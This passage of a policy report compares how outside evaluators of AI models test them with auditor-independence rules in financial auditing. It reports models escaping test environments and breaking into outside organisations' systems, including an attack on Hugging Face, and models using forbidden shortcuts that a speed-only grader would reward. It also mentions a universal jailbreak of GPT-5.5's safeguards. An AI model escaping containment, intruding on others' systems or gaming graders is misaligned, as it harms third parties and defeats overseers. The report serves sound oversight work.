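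The annex is guidance rather than a requirement. It concerns conventional systems, so applying it to AI evaluation is an inference, but a fairly direct one. An outside evaluator that borrows the company's parser could first test it on logs with known correct verdicts, including "13 passed, 1 warning" and "12 passed, 1 failed". The evaluator could also test a shared grader on gold transcripts and, for a shared environment, check the memory limit and confirm that a program inside cannot reach the internet.

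Another precedent concerns tools that pass a hidden fault to their successors. A compiler turns the source code people write into a program a computer can run, and engineers often use the old version of a compiler to build the new one. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how someone could corrupt a compiler so that it would recognise its own source code and insert the corruption into each new version. Anyone who read the source code would find nothing wrong with it.

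David A. Wheeler set out a test for such tampering, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and later in his doctoral dissertation. It needs a second, unrelated compiler and works as follows:

1. Use the unrelated compiler to build the suspect compiler from its published source code. The resulting program will differ from the suspect compiler in its details, because the two compilers generate code differently, but it should do the same job.
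2. Use that program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the version that the suspect compiler produces when it compiles its own source.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, both versions come from the same source by the same method and should be identical. A difference means something other than the source code affected the result. The cause might be tampering or something harmless, such as a date stored in the file. If the two versions match, the program corresponds to its source, though the source may still be bad.

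The second compiler can have bugs and be no better than the first, as long as it doesn't contain the same corruption. Likewise, an outsider's harness can expose errors in a company's harness without being better, provided its own errors are different.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because different programmers had trouble with the same difficult cases. Evaluation harnesses written by two teams, or by two models, could also fail together.

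### Comparing two harnesses item by item

Wheeler's exact comparison works because a compiler normally gives the same output for the same input. A language model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so the closest equivalent is to compare how the two harnesses grade the same saved transcripts before comparing new runs. The procedure below is an inference from the two precedents, and no rule prescribes it.

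The company and the outsider first agree on the tasks, the exact version of the model and the budget for each attempt. The outsider then applies its own parser and grader to the company's saved transcripts. Suppose that the company's harness passes 72 of M5's 100 transcripts and the outsider's passes 66:

| | Outsider passes | Outsider fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company passes | 62 | 10 | 72 |
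| Company fails | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The totals differ by only 6, but the harnesses scored 14 transcripts differently. If 7 of those differences had gone each way, the totals would have matched, and anyone who compared only the totals would have found no problem.

People then trace each disagreement to its cause:

| Disagreement | Transcripts | Cause | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
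| Only the company passes it | 7 | The company's parser accepts logs that contain a failed test | Fail |
| Only the company passes it | 3 | The outsider's parser rejects logs that end in a warning | Pass |
| Only the outsider passes it | 3 | The company's tests contradict the written instruction | Pass |
| Only the outsider passes it | 1 | The instruction has two reasonable readings | None; drop the task |

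The corrected score is 62 + 3 + 3 = 68 passes out of 99 tasks, or about 69%. Both harnesses gave wrong scores, so replacing the company's figure with the outsider's would still have left an incorrect score.

The 86 agreements also need some checking, since both harnesses may make the same mistake. If people read 30 of them at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten is wrong. A person who knows the subject could tighten this loose limit by looking first at transcripts where a shared mistake seems likely, such as those that involve rounding.

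Comparing saved transcripts does not test the environment or the tool interface, because both affected the run before the transcript was saved. To test them, each organisation has to run the model again in its own harness, and the results will vary by chance. If M5 solves a task half the time, single runs in two good harnesses will disagree half the time. With 20 such tasks, the organisations would have about ten disagreements to investigate that were due only to chance. Repeated runs help. If M5 solves a task nine times out of ten in one harness and twice out of ten in the other, the difference deserves attention, but a difference between seven and five does not.

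To find the cause, engineers can swap one part at a time. If M5 fails in the outsider's container but succeeds when the outsider uses the company's container, the cause is probably a difference between the containers, such as a memory limit or a missing file. If swapping the container makes no difference, they can swap the tool interface next.

### When an outsider's harness gets too little out of the model

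The main objection to separate tooling is that an outsider may build a harness in which the model does badly. The company has spent months learning which tools, instructions and time limits suit its model, while an outsider may have only a week or two. The company would have good reason to dispute a low score that makes its product look bad, but little reason to dispute one that makes the model look less dangerous.

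The choice of scaffold can have a large effect on a model's measured performance. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code that does much of the computation in AI systems. The model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the result from just under a working day of expert work to more than a working week.

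Anthropic built both scaffolds, so the result doesn't show an outsider failing. It suggests that even the developer's usual setup can fall far short of what a model can do, and an outsider with less experience could do worse. Both figures are best results rather than averages, and best results tend to rise with more attempts.

A higher score doesn't always come from better elicitation. When Anthropic had Claude compare results across its automated research tests, the comparison revealed grading failures and solutions that the rules of a kernel test explicitly forbade. It is unclear whether these problems affected the 427-fold result, but a grader that measures only speed would give credit for a forbidden shortcut as well as a real improvement.

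OpenAI's May 2026 guidance says evaluators should choose a harness based on the claim they want to support. To show the best a model can do, they should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. To show that safeguards hold, they should use the strongest credible attack. The guidance is voluntary and does not cover tests of misalignment. OpenAI says researchers need to learn more about how the harness affects those tests.

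OpenAI gives two examples of how a test setup can lower a model's score. On OpenAI's own cyber tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant information as a long session grows. An outside evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would underestimate the model. In AISI's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units in which models process text) improved results by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. When performance is still rising, OpenAI recommends describing the score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

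OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding tool. This makes them less likely to underestimate a model, but it also puts OpenAI's own software back into the independent test. If an evaluator used only Codex, any fault in how Codex passes commands or handles errors would also affect the evaluator's results.

One proposal, though no rule requires it, is to run the model in both a company-specific setup and a standard one and publish both scores. Readers could then choose the score that suits their question, usually the higher one for assessing a dangerous capability and the standard one for comparing models. Running both takes roughly twice the computing, plus staff time to maintain two setups.

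The two scores are most useful when somebody explains the gap. Suppose M5 scores 75% in the company's setup and 61% in the outsider's. The outsider can apply its own grader to the transcripts from the company's setup. If they still score about 75%, M5 did better work there, and the outsider's harness limited its performance. If they fall to 61%, the company's grading was too generous. If they land in between, both explanations are partly true. Readers would have to guess the reason for the gap if the evaluator published only one score.

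### Tools built with the tested company's models

An outside evaluator that writes its own harness with the company's model can also lose some of its technical independence, even if it borrows none of the company's code. In the billing example, M5's predecessor could make the same rounding mistake in an independent organisation's tests as in the company's.

While testing the safeguards on GPT-5.5, AISI used OpenAI's own tool, Codex, to create a custom harness that strengthened its attack. AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack pattern that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. Codex's involvement doesn't weaken that finding, because people can read the model's answers and see that the attack worked. If AISI had found nothing, readers would have had reason to ask whether a tool from another lineage would have built a stronger attack. Results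 from a harness written by the tested company's model are therefore better evidence when they reveal a problem than when they don't.

METR's use of free tokens raises a similar question. METR depends on donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it says that it uses "significant free tokens" from those companies for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator needs tokens to test a commercial model. The tokens for engineering matter more here because that work could include building a grader, though it could also be unrelated to evaluation, such as work on METR's website.

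METR says that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though it says that some decline it and that payment never depends on the results. OpenAI counts credits for using its models as compensation, so it could describe free credits as compensation when METR would not. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, takes the opposite view from METR on pay, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated for their work.

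Who pays an evaluator and who wrote its tooling are separate problems. A paid evaluator whose staff wrote the grader by hand may have more independent tooling than an unpaid one that asked the tested company's model to write it. An evaluator could reduce the authorship problem by using a model from a different lineage to write its harness, or by having people write the parser and grader, which are often small parts of the code. Evaluators that use a single harness to test models from several companies can't always avoid testing a model related to the one that wrote it, but they could at least publish their own provenance records.

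### One contractor for four laboratories

Several companies may also hire the same outside evaluator. Irregular, a security-testing company, builds environments in which AI models attempt cyberattacks on simulated targets. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that models in some of these environments could reach the real internet, and that some had broken into outside organisations' systems. CyberScoop quotes Irregular as saying that internet access was "unintentionally made available".

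The affected companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic retrospectively reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, all involving Irregular's environment. A later count found four, all in evaluations built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, quote Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

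Two separate incidents involving OpenAI are easy to confuse. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) lists one at Irregular, which OpenAI reported on 4 August. The better-known attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had a different cause. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape a test environment.

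Google's involvement became public last. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Irregular would not say on 7 August whether other clients had the same problem. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular had told all four companies in late July, and the companies disclosed their cases separately.

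According to the accounts, the problem came from a misconfiguration and, in Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with Irregular, rather than from model-written code. The fault was in the environment, not the grading. But the cases show that four companies' tests can fail together even when an outsider runs them.

Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of leaving its environment open to the internet. If four companies hire four evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four environments are open is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, and the chance that at least one is open is about 19%. If all four companies use one contractor with one configuration, both chances are 5%. Sharing a contractor therefore lowers the chance of any failure but greatly raises the chance that all four environments fail together. The companies also lose one way of noticing the mistake, because none of them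 has results from a differently built environment to compare with the others.

A shared contractor has advantages too. It can build up expertise that four small teams would lack, and it can fix every client's tests with one correction. A qualification test of the kind IEEE 1012 recommends for shared tools might have been enough here, if it had included trying to reach the internet from inside each environment before the model started work.

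Outside evaluators share software as well as contractors. Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, began at AISI. METR moved its evaluations to Inspect from its own framework, Vivaria. Apollo Research also gave up its own framework for Inspect, citing Inspect's extra features and the quality of its development team in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* describes a related collection of ready-made tests, used by AISI, METR, the research institute RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A fault in Inspect's handling of tool calls could therefore affect several organisations that readers regard as separate checks.

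Open code with many users gives people more chances to notice such a fault, which is one reason to treat widely used tools more leniently. But Inspect changes quickly, and a long record of use is little evidence about a feature added last week. When METR moved to Inspect, it re-evaluated models in it and reported the change. It had also expanded its tasks, so simply comparing old and new results would not separate the effects of the two changes. An evaluator that keeps its old framework running could isolate the framework's effect by testing one model on the same tasks in both, and could repeat the check after each major update.

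## What financial auditing requires of auditors

Auditors of listed companies have much less freedom than outside evaluators of AI models, who mostly decide for themselves how far to depend on the company they test. Auditors check whether a company's financial statements give a fair account of its business. Investors who never see the books rely on the auditor's opinion, but the company pays for the audit. Legislators and regulators have therefore set detailed limits on what an auditor may own in a client, sell to it or receive from it.

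### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact when nothing improper influences their judgement, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider would believe this. The rules require both, because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind. An auditor who owns shares in a client may still audit it honestly, but investors can't tell whether they did.

Under Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an accountant is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the accountant could not judge impartially. The international ethics code for accountants uses a similar imaginary observer, a "reasonable and informed third party", according to *Exploring The IESBA Code*, a guide from IFAC, the accountancy profession's global federation.

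An auditor who appears to lack independence cannot fix that by doing the audit well. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017) quotes a 1989 letter in which the Commission told the audit firm Arthur Andersen that sharing profits with a client impairs independence even if the auditor does the audit objectively and critically.

The international code names five threats to independence:

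| Threat | What may distort the auditor's judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest of the auditor's own | A partner owns the client's shares |
| Self-review | Earlier work by the auditor or the auditor's firm | The firm built the software that calculates the client's revenue |
| Advocacy | Having argued the client's case | The firm promotes the client's shares to investors |
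| Familiarity | A long or close relationship | One partner has led the audit for 15 years |
| Intimidation | Pressure, real or perceived | The client threatens to change firms over a disputed entry |

Self-review includes reviewing colleagues' work, so a firm can't avoid the threat by having one department build a system and another audit it. Under the code, accountants should generally identify a threat, judge how serious it is, and then remove its cause, apply a safeguard or turn down the work. But since December 2022, the code has barred audit firms from selling listed companies and other public-interest clients any service that might create a self-review threat to the audit, whatever safeguards the firm offers. The code is binding only where a country or professional body adopts it, and the United States has its own rules.

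### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Many of the US rules date from the collapse of Enron, an energy company that used partnerships run by its own staff to hide debts and losses. Arthur Andersen was both its auditor and its consultant. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work. According to the Powers Report, a 2002 investigation for Enron's board, Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on transactions with some of these partnerships. It then audited accounts that included those transactions.

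Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated several years of profits by a total of more than half a billion dollars, and filed for bankruptcy in December. A jury convicted Enron's auditor, Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already stopped auditing listed companies.

Andersen was judging the results of its own advice with a large income at stake, though none of this proves that it approved bad accounts to protect its consulting fees. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned many combinations of auditing and consulting. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work.

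### Services that US auditors can't sell to a client

Under Rule 2-01, an auditor loses its independence if it provides an audit client with any of ten kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit work and management. Another is designing or implementing a system that "aggregates source data underlying the financial statements" or produces information significant to them. The auditor may do this work only if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit won't cover the system's results.

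The SEC's staff interpret that exception narrowly. They presume the audit will cover the results, and they don't accept the argument that a subsidiary is too small to matter, because deciding which subsidiaries matter is part of the audit.

In two answers about tax software, the staff says an audit firm may sell a client a program that only prepares tax returns, if the client's audit committee approves. The firm may not sell an add-on that uses the same data to produce the tax figures in the financial statements. The ban applies even if the client's employees copy the add-on's output into the ledger by hand, since the auditor would still be checking figures from its own software.

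The staff also say that an accounting firm is not independent for an audit year in which the client starts using a financial system the firm helped design, even if the firm did that work before it became the auditor. A firm cannot restore its independence for a year in which it sold the client a banned service. If the client later has to correct that year's accounts, another firm must re-audit them. These answers are staff views that the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved, but Rule 2-01 is binding.

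Sarbanes-Oxley banned auditors from designing or implementing software related to their audit clients' financial reporting in 2002, but the SEC later found that PwC had done this work for a client, among other violations. In 2019, PwC agreed to pay more than $7.9 million without admitting or denying the findings.

### Rules about people, fees and disclosure

Sarbanes-Oxley and Rule 2-01 also limit how familiar auditors can become with a client by requiring partners to rotate. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it can serve for up to five consecutive years and must then stay out of both roles for five years. Other senior audit partners can serve for up to seven years and must then take two years off from the client's audit. The firm itself can keep the client indefinitely. Very small firms are exempt from partner rotation if the PCAOB reviews the audits concerned at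 least every three years.

A cooling-off rule covers auditors who go to work for a client. If someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer, for example, the firm generally loses its independence unless that person left the team at least a year before work on the current audit began. Without the rule, auditors might go easy on a future employer or on a former colleague, who would also know how they test.

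The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved control of the audit from the company's managers to its audit committee, a group of directors who must be independent of management. The committee hires the auditor, sets its pay and approves almost all of its non-audit services in advance. Managers therefore lose some of their power to threaten an auditor with dismissal, but the company still pays the auditor.

The auditor's pay also can't depend on what it finds. Under Rule 2-01 and the PCAOB's Rule 3521 (summarised in Law Journal Newsletters, 2005), a firm is not independent if it accepts a contingent fee from an audit client. An audit partner can't earn a bonus for selling that client other services either.

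According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Staff Provides Guidance on Audit Committee Communications*, the PCAOB's Rule 3526 requires an auditor, at least once a year, to describe in writing every relationship with the client that might reasonably affect its independence, and to discuss the possible effects with the audit committee. vLex's *Communication with Audit Committees About Independence* states that a new auditor must do this before accepting the job. Investors don't receive the description, though companies must publish how much they pay their auditors for audit and other work.

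The SEC's rule *Auditor independence* (2003) makes it unlawful for an auditor to breach the provisions on banned services, partner rotation, cooling-off periods and audit committee approval.

### Firm rotation and fee caps in Europe

The European Union goes further. Its 2014 audit regulation, which has applied to listed companies, banks and insurers since June 2016, requires them to change audit firms after ten years and bars the old firm from returning for four years. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if it hires two firms to audit it jointly.

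The regulation also caps the yearly fees an auditor can earn from a company for permitted non-audit services at 70% of the average annual audit fee the company paid it over the previous three years. US law neither caps these fees nor requires companies to rotate audit firms.

Under European rules, a firm that wants to audit a company's 2028 accounts can't design or implement financial IT systems for that company in 2027. Most of the other banned services are prohibited only from the start of the audited year.

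### Testing a report from the client's software

Independence rules limit what an auditor may build for a client, but every auditor has to use information that the client's own systems produce. Under AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, the auditor should test the accuracy and completeness of this information, or the company's controls over them, and should judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for its purpose. In PCAOB standards, "should" means that auditors must comply unless they can show that another method achieved the same objective. The international standard, ISA 500, contains a similar requirement.

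The customers of a hypothetical wholesaler owe it $10 million, and it deducts an allowance for debts it doesn't expect to collect. To calculate the allowance, its software sorts unpaid invoices by age, and the company applies a higher percentage to older ones. But when a clerk edits an invoice, perhaps to correct an address, a fault in the software replaces the invoice's date with the date of the edit. As a result, $400,000 of old invoices appear to be new.

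| Age of invoice | Allowance rate | Amount in report | Allowance from report | True amount | True allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 days | 1% | $6.0m | $60,000 | $5.6m | $56,000 |
| 31–60 days | 5% | $2.5m | $125,000 | $2.5m | $125,000 |
| 61–90 days | 20% | $1.0m | $200,000 | $1.0m | $200,000 |
| Over 90 days | 50% | $0.5m | $250,000 | $0.9m | $450,000 |
| Total | | $10.0m | $635,000 | $10.0m | $831,000 |

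The allowance is $196,000 too low, so the company overstates its profit before tax by the same amount. Comparing the report's total with the ledger would not reveal this, because both show $10 million.

To test accuracy, the auditor picks invoices from the report and compares them with the original orders and delivery papers, which show the true dates. If the auditor picks 60 at random, with each invoice's chance of selection proportional to its value, each pick has a 4% chance of being misdated. The chance that the sample contains no misdated invoices is 0.96^60, or about 9%. An auditor who suspects that old debts are listed as new ones can draw all 60 from the newest band, where misdated invoices make up 6.7% of the value. The chance of finding none then falls below 2%.

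To test completeness, the auditor works in the opposite direction, starting from delivery papers for goods that customers haven't paid for and looking for each sale in the report. A sample drawn from the report can't include an invoice that the software left out.

The auditor could also load the invoice data into a separate program and sort it again. This would catch a sorting error but not the wrong dates, because both programs would read the same altered field. The auditor needs dates from a source that the client's software can't change, such as the delivery company's records.

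Alternatively, the auditor can test the controls. The auditor enters invoices with known dates, edits one and checks that the report still gives the right ages. The auditor can rely on a successful test in later years, which the PCAOB calls benchmarking, but only if the company controls well who can change the program and the auditor confirms that nobody has changed it.

Even an accurate and complete report may be too coarse. This one puts a 100-day-old debt in the same band as a two-year-old one, so the auditor may need a more detailed version to judge whether 50% is a reasonable rate.

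In a 2013 practice alert, the PCAOB's staff reported that inspectors had found auditors relying on system-generated reports without adequately testing them. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB has extended the testing duty to electronic information that a company receives from outsiders and passes on to the auditor, such as a bank's transaction file. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and test either whether the company altered it or the controls that would prevent alteration.

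Auditors' separate duty to report on internal controls may apply to fewer companies in future. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) describes a 19 May proposal to exempt most listed companies from hiring an auditor to test those controls. Auditors of exempt companies would still have to test the reports they use as evidence, but they would probably know less about the systems that produce those reports.

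### Technology from the audit firm, and the auditor's own AI

Audit firms can now sell clients software to do work that the firms' staff once did. Revisions to the international code that took effect in December 2024 closed this potential loophole by applying the rules for a service to any technology a firm sells or licenses to perform it. A firm therefore can't license an AI bookkeeping tool to a listed audit client if the tool's entries would end up in the accounts that the firm audits.

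The revisions also cover technology that accountants use. Before relying on its output, accountants have to decide whether the technology suits the purpose. Under the code, a self-review threat can arise when the accountant's own firm put its knowledge or judgement into the technology. This does not ban in-house tools, but it means a firm cannot treat a result from its own software as an outside opinion.

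Regulators have said less about auditors' AI and have mostly chosen advice over new rules. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance in June 2025 on how firms might document AI tools, without adding requirements. In a review published the same day, it found that the largest firms were not formally measuring how automated tools affected audit quality. In the United States, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho) reports that SEC staff might issue reminders about appropriate use but don't plan prescriptive guidance for now, because the technology is changing quickly.

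None of these rules appears to address an auditor and a client that use the same outside company's language model. The auditor would have no financial interest in the client and would not have built the client's system, but the model could misread an unusual contract the same way for both.

The US independence rules are under review. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reported in May that Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, wanted the PCAOB to reconsider ethics rules it had adopted as a temporary measure more than two decades earlier. Where those rules overlap with the SEC's, auditors have to follow the stricter one, according to the PCAOB's *Ethics & Independence*. Business Report's *The SEC may make audits less complicated* reports that critics fear consolidating the rules could weaken the safeguards, and that later rule changes could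 cover how independence applies as companies use AI in financial reporting.

*SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that Hohl denies the SEC is trying to weaken the rules. He said in June that his office would first update the staff's answers to common questions, and that it was still listening to views on AI and on private equity's investments in audit firms. He also relayed one company's complaint that the restrictions left it with no choice of auditor. Large multinationals need a firm that works worldwide, and few firms do. Auditors can't sell certain services to the companies they audit, so if a company buys those services from all but one of these firms, only the remaining firm can audit it.

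Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reports that in early November the SEC gave final approval to QC 1000, the PCAOB's new quality-control standard, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. The standard covers the systems a firm uses to keep its audits sound, including those for monitoring its independence, and leaves the restrictions in Rule 2-01 in place.

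### Evidence on consulting fees

Researchers can't directly observe whether an auditor gave in to a client, so they look for signs in the accounts, such as large discretionary accruals. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on management's estimates and that the company's ordinary business doesn't explain. When they are large, the auditor may have let managers choose convenient estimates.

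Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies paying their auditors relatively more for non-audit work had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts. A year later, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew showed that the accruals result depended on the measure used and largely disappeared after adjusting for company performance. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no sign that higher non-audit fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might not survive.

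The most relevant study for the ban on systems design is by Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), who compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. They used fee data from before the ban, some of it confidential. Fees for designing financial systems had no significant link to later corrections. Higher fees for tax services were associated with fewer corrections, and higher fees for unspecified other services with more.

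These studies support the ban only weakly, but they do not show that it was a mistake. Companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from those that don't, and corrections reveal only the errors that somebody found. An auditor who built a faulty system might also fail to notice the fault, and the company would then appear to have no errors in the data. Even a harmless service can make an auditor appear less independent, which these studies did not measure.

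### Evidence on rotation

Results on rotation are mixed too. In Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor who had studied partner and firm rotation with two colleagues, said that auditors and clients grow more familiar over time. But he had found no significant advantage in changing the firm rather than the partner. He said a new partner needs two or three years to learn a client's business, and a new firm perhaps a year longer. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge replied that changing the partner leaves the relationship between the audit firm and the client intact.

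Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited earnings there was lower in a new audit firm's first three years than later. Familiarity may make auditors lenient, but they also need to know a business to recognise what is unusual in it.

Partner rotation has better evidence behind it. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese data on the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts, which measure an auditor's work more directly than accruals do. Auditors required more corrections in a departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first. The new partner may have noticed problems that the previous one had missed, and the departing partner may have been more careful because a successor would soon look at the same accounts.

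### The Gujarat experiment

Under all these rules, the company still pays its own auditor. The strongest evidence on changing that arrangement comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, not from financial audits. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories, in which a randomly chosen half stayed in the existing system.

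For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate teams repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

In the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

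The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, repeated measurements and bonuses together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from each. It also began with a badly corrupted system, which left more room for improvement than most financial audits would. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but much of a financial audit concerns estimates that nobody can check at the time, such as how many of the wholesaler's customers will eventually pay.

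## How AI standards and laws compare with the auditing rules

Most of the rules for AI evaluators are less than two years old. Several limit who may evaluate a model and how close the evaluator may be to the model's developer. None appears to cover who or what writes the evaluation software.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contain the most detailed requirements. The other sources are laws, a European code of practice and promises by AI companies.

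| Instrument | Force | Who must be independent of whom | Closest it comes to the authorship of a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | The outside evaluator, of the developer | The evaluator chooses its own methods |
| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | The auditor, of the audited company | The auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | The external evaluator, of the developer | Developers keep safety records for ten years |
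| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | The auditor, of the developer | An audit might check a developer's own promises about its tests |
| California SB 813 | Binding on a state agency, optional for developers | The verification organisation, of the party it assesses | Applicants describe their technologies and methods |
| California AB 1405 | Binding on AI auditors | The auditor, under standards for independence | Nothing apparent |
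| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor, of the company | Nothing apparent |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Voluntary | Evaluators inside the company, of that company | Evaluators might see the harness's code |

### Standards from evaluators and researchers

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum terms for an outside evaluator's work with a developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises its main conditions. The evaluator should be able to query the model freely and, ideally, inspect its internals. It needs enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests. It also decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

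Under AEF-1, evaluators have to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their pay can't depend on their findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a further rule that anyone who holds shares in the developer, or has an immediate relative who does, should not take part in the evaluation.

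An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still have M5, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, write the grader for a test of M5. Control over its methods allows the evaluator to build its own harness but doesn't require it to.

Brundage and colleagues, who work at evaluators, universities and policy institutes, want auditors to examine whole companies rather than single models. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates that they describe as very uncertain:

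| Level | Time | What the auditor works from | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Access through an API, and largely the company's own statements | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | Logs, internal documents, staff interviews and a repeated sample of the company's evaluations | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
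| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-2 auditor could catch a company that reported only its favourable results. But the auditor might repeat an evaluation with the company's own overly lenient parser, get the same wrong score, and truthfully report that it had reproduced the result.

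Brundage and colleagues say that audit teams at AAL-4 should have "no shared dependencies". They don't apply this condition to coding models, but two teams whose harnesses were written by the same coding model would arguably break it.

Brundage and colleagues borrow heavily from auditing in their conflict-of-interest rules. A lead auditor should hold no shares in the audited company, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. Audit firms should keep audits separate from consulting and shouldn't depend heavily on one client. Other professions often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but Brundage and colleagues warn that AI may need a higher limit because so few companies build frontier models. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. If long periods would exclude too many experts,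 a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under someone else's lead.

### The European code and the American laws

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories document external evaluations in a report on each model and keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years. If those records included the harness's change history, a regulator could find out years later which model had edited a grader.

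The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, welcomed a draft rule that would give the Commission access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything a developer's employees can reach. That access might include the harness's code, though the draft appears to be meant for examining the model rather than the software that tests it.

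Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, large developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the California and New York laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves. Kalkar and colleagues date the first Illinois audits to 2028 and report that auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies. Since the developer hires the auditor, this presumably rules out shareholdings and heavy dependence, but not all payment.

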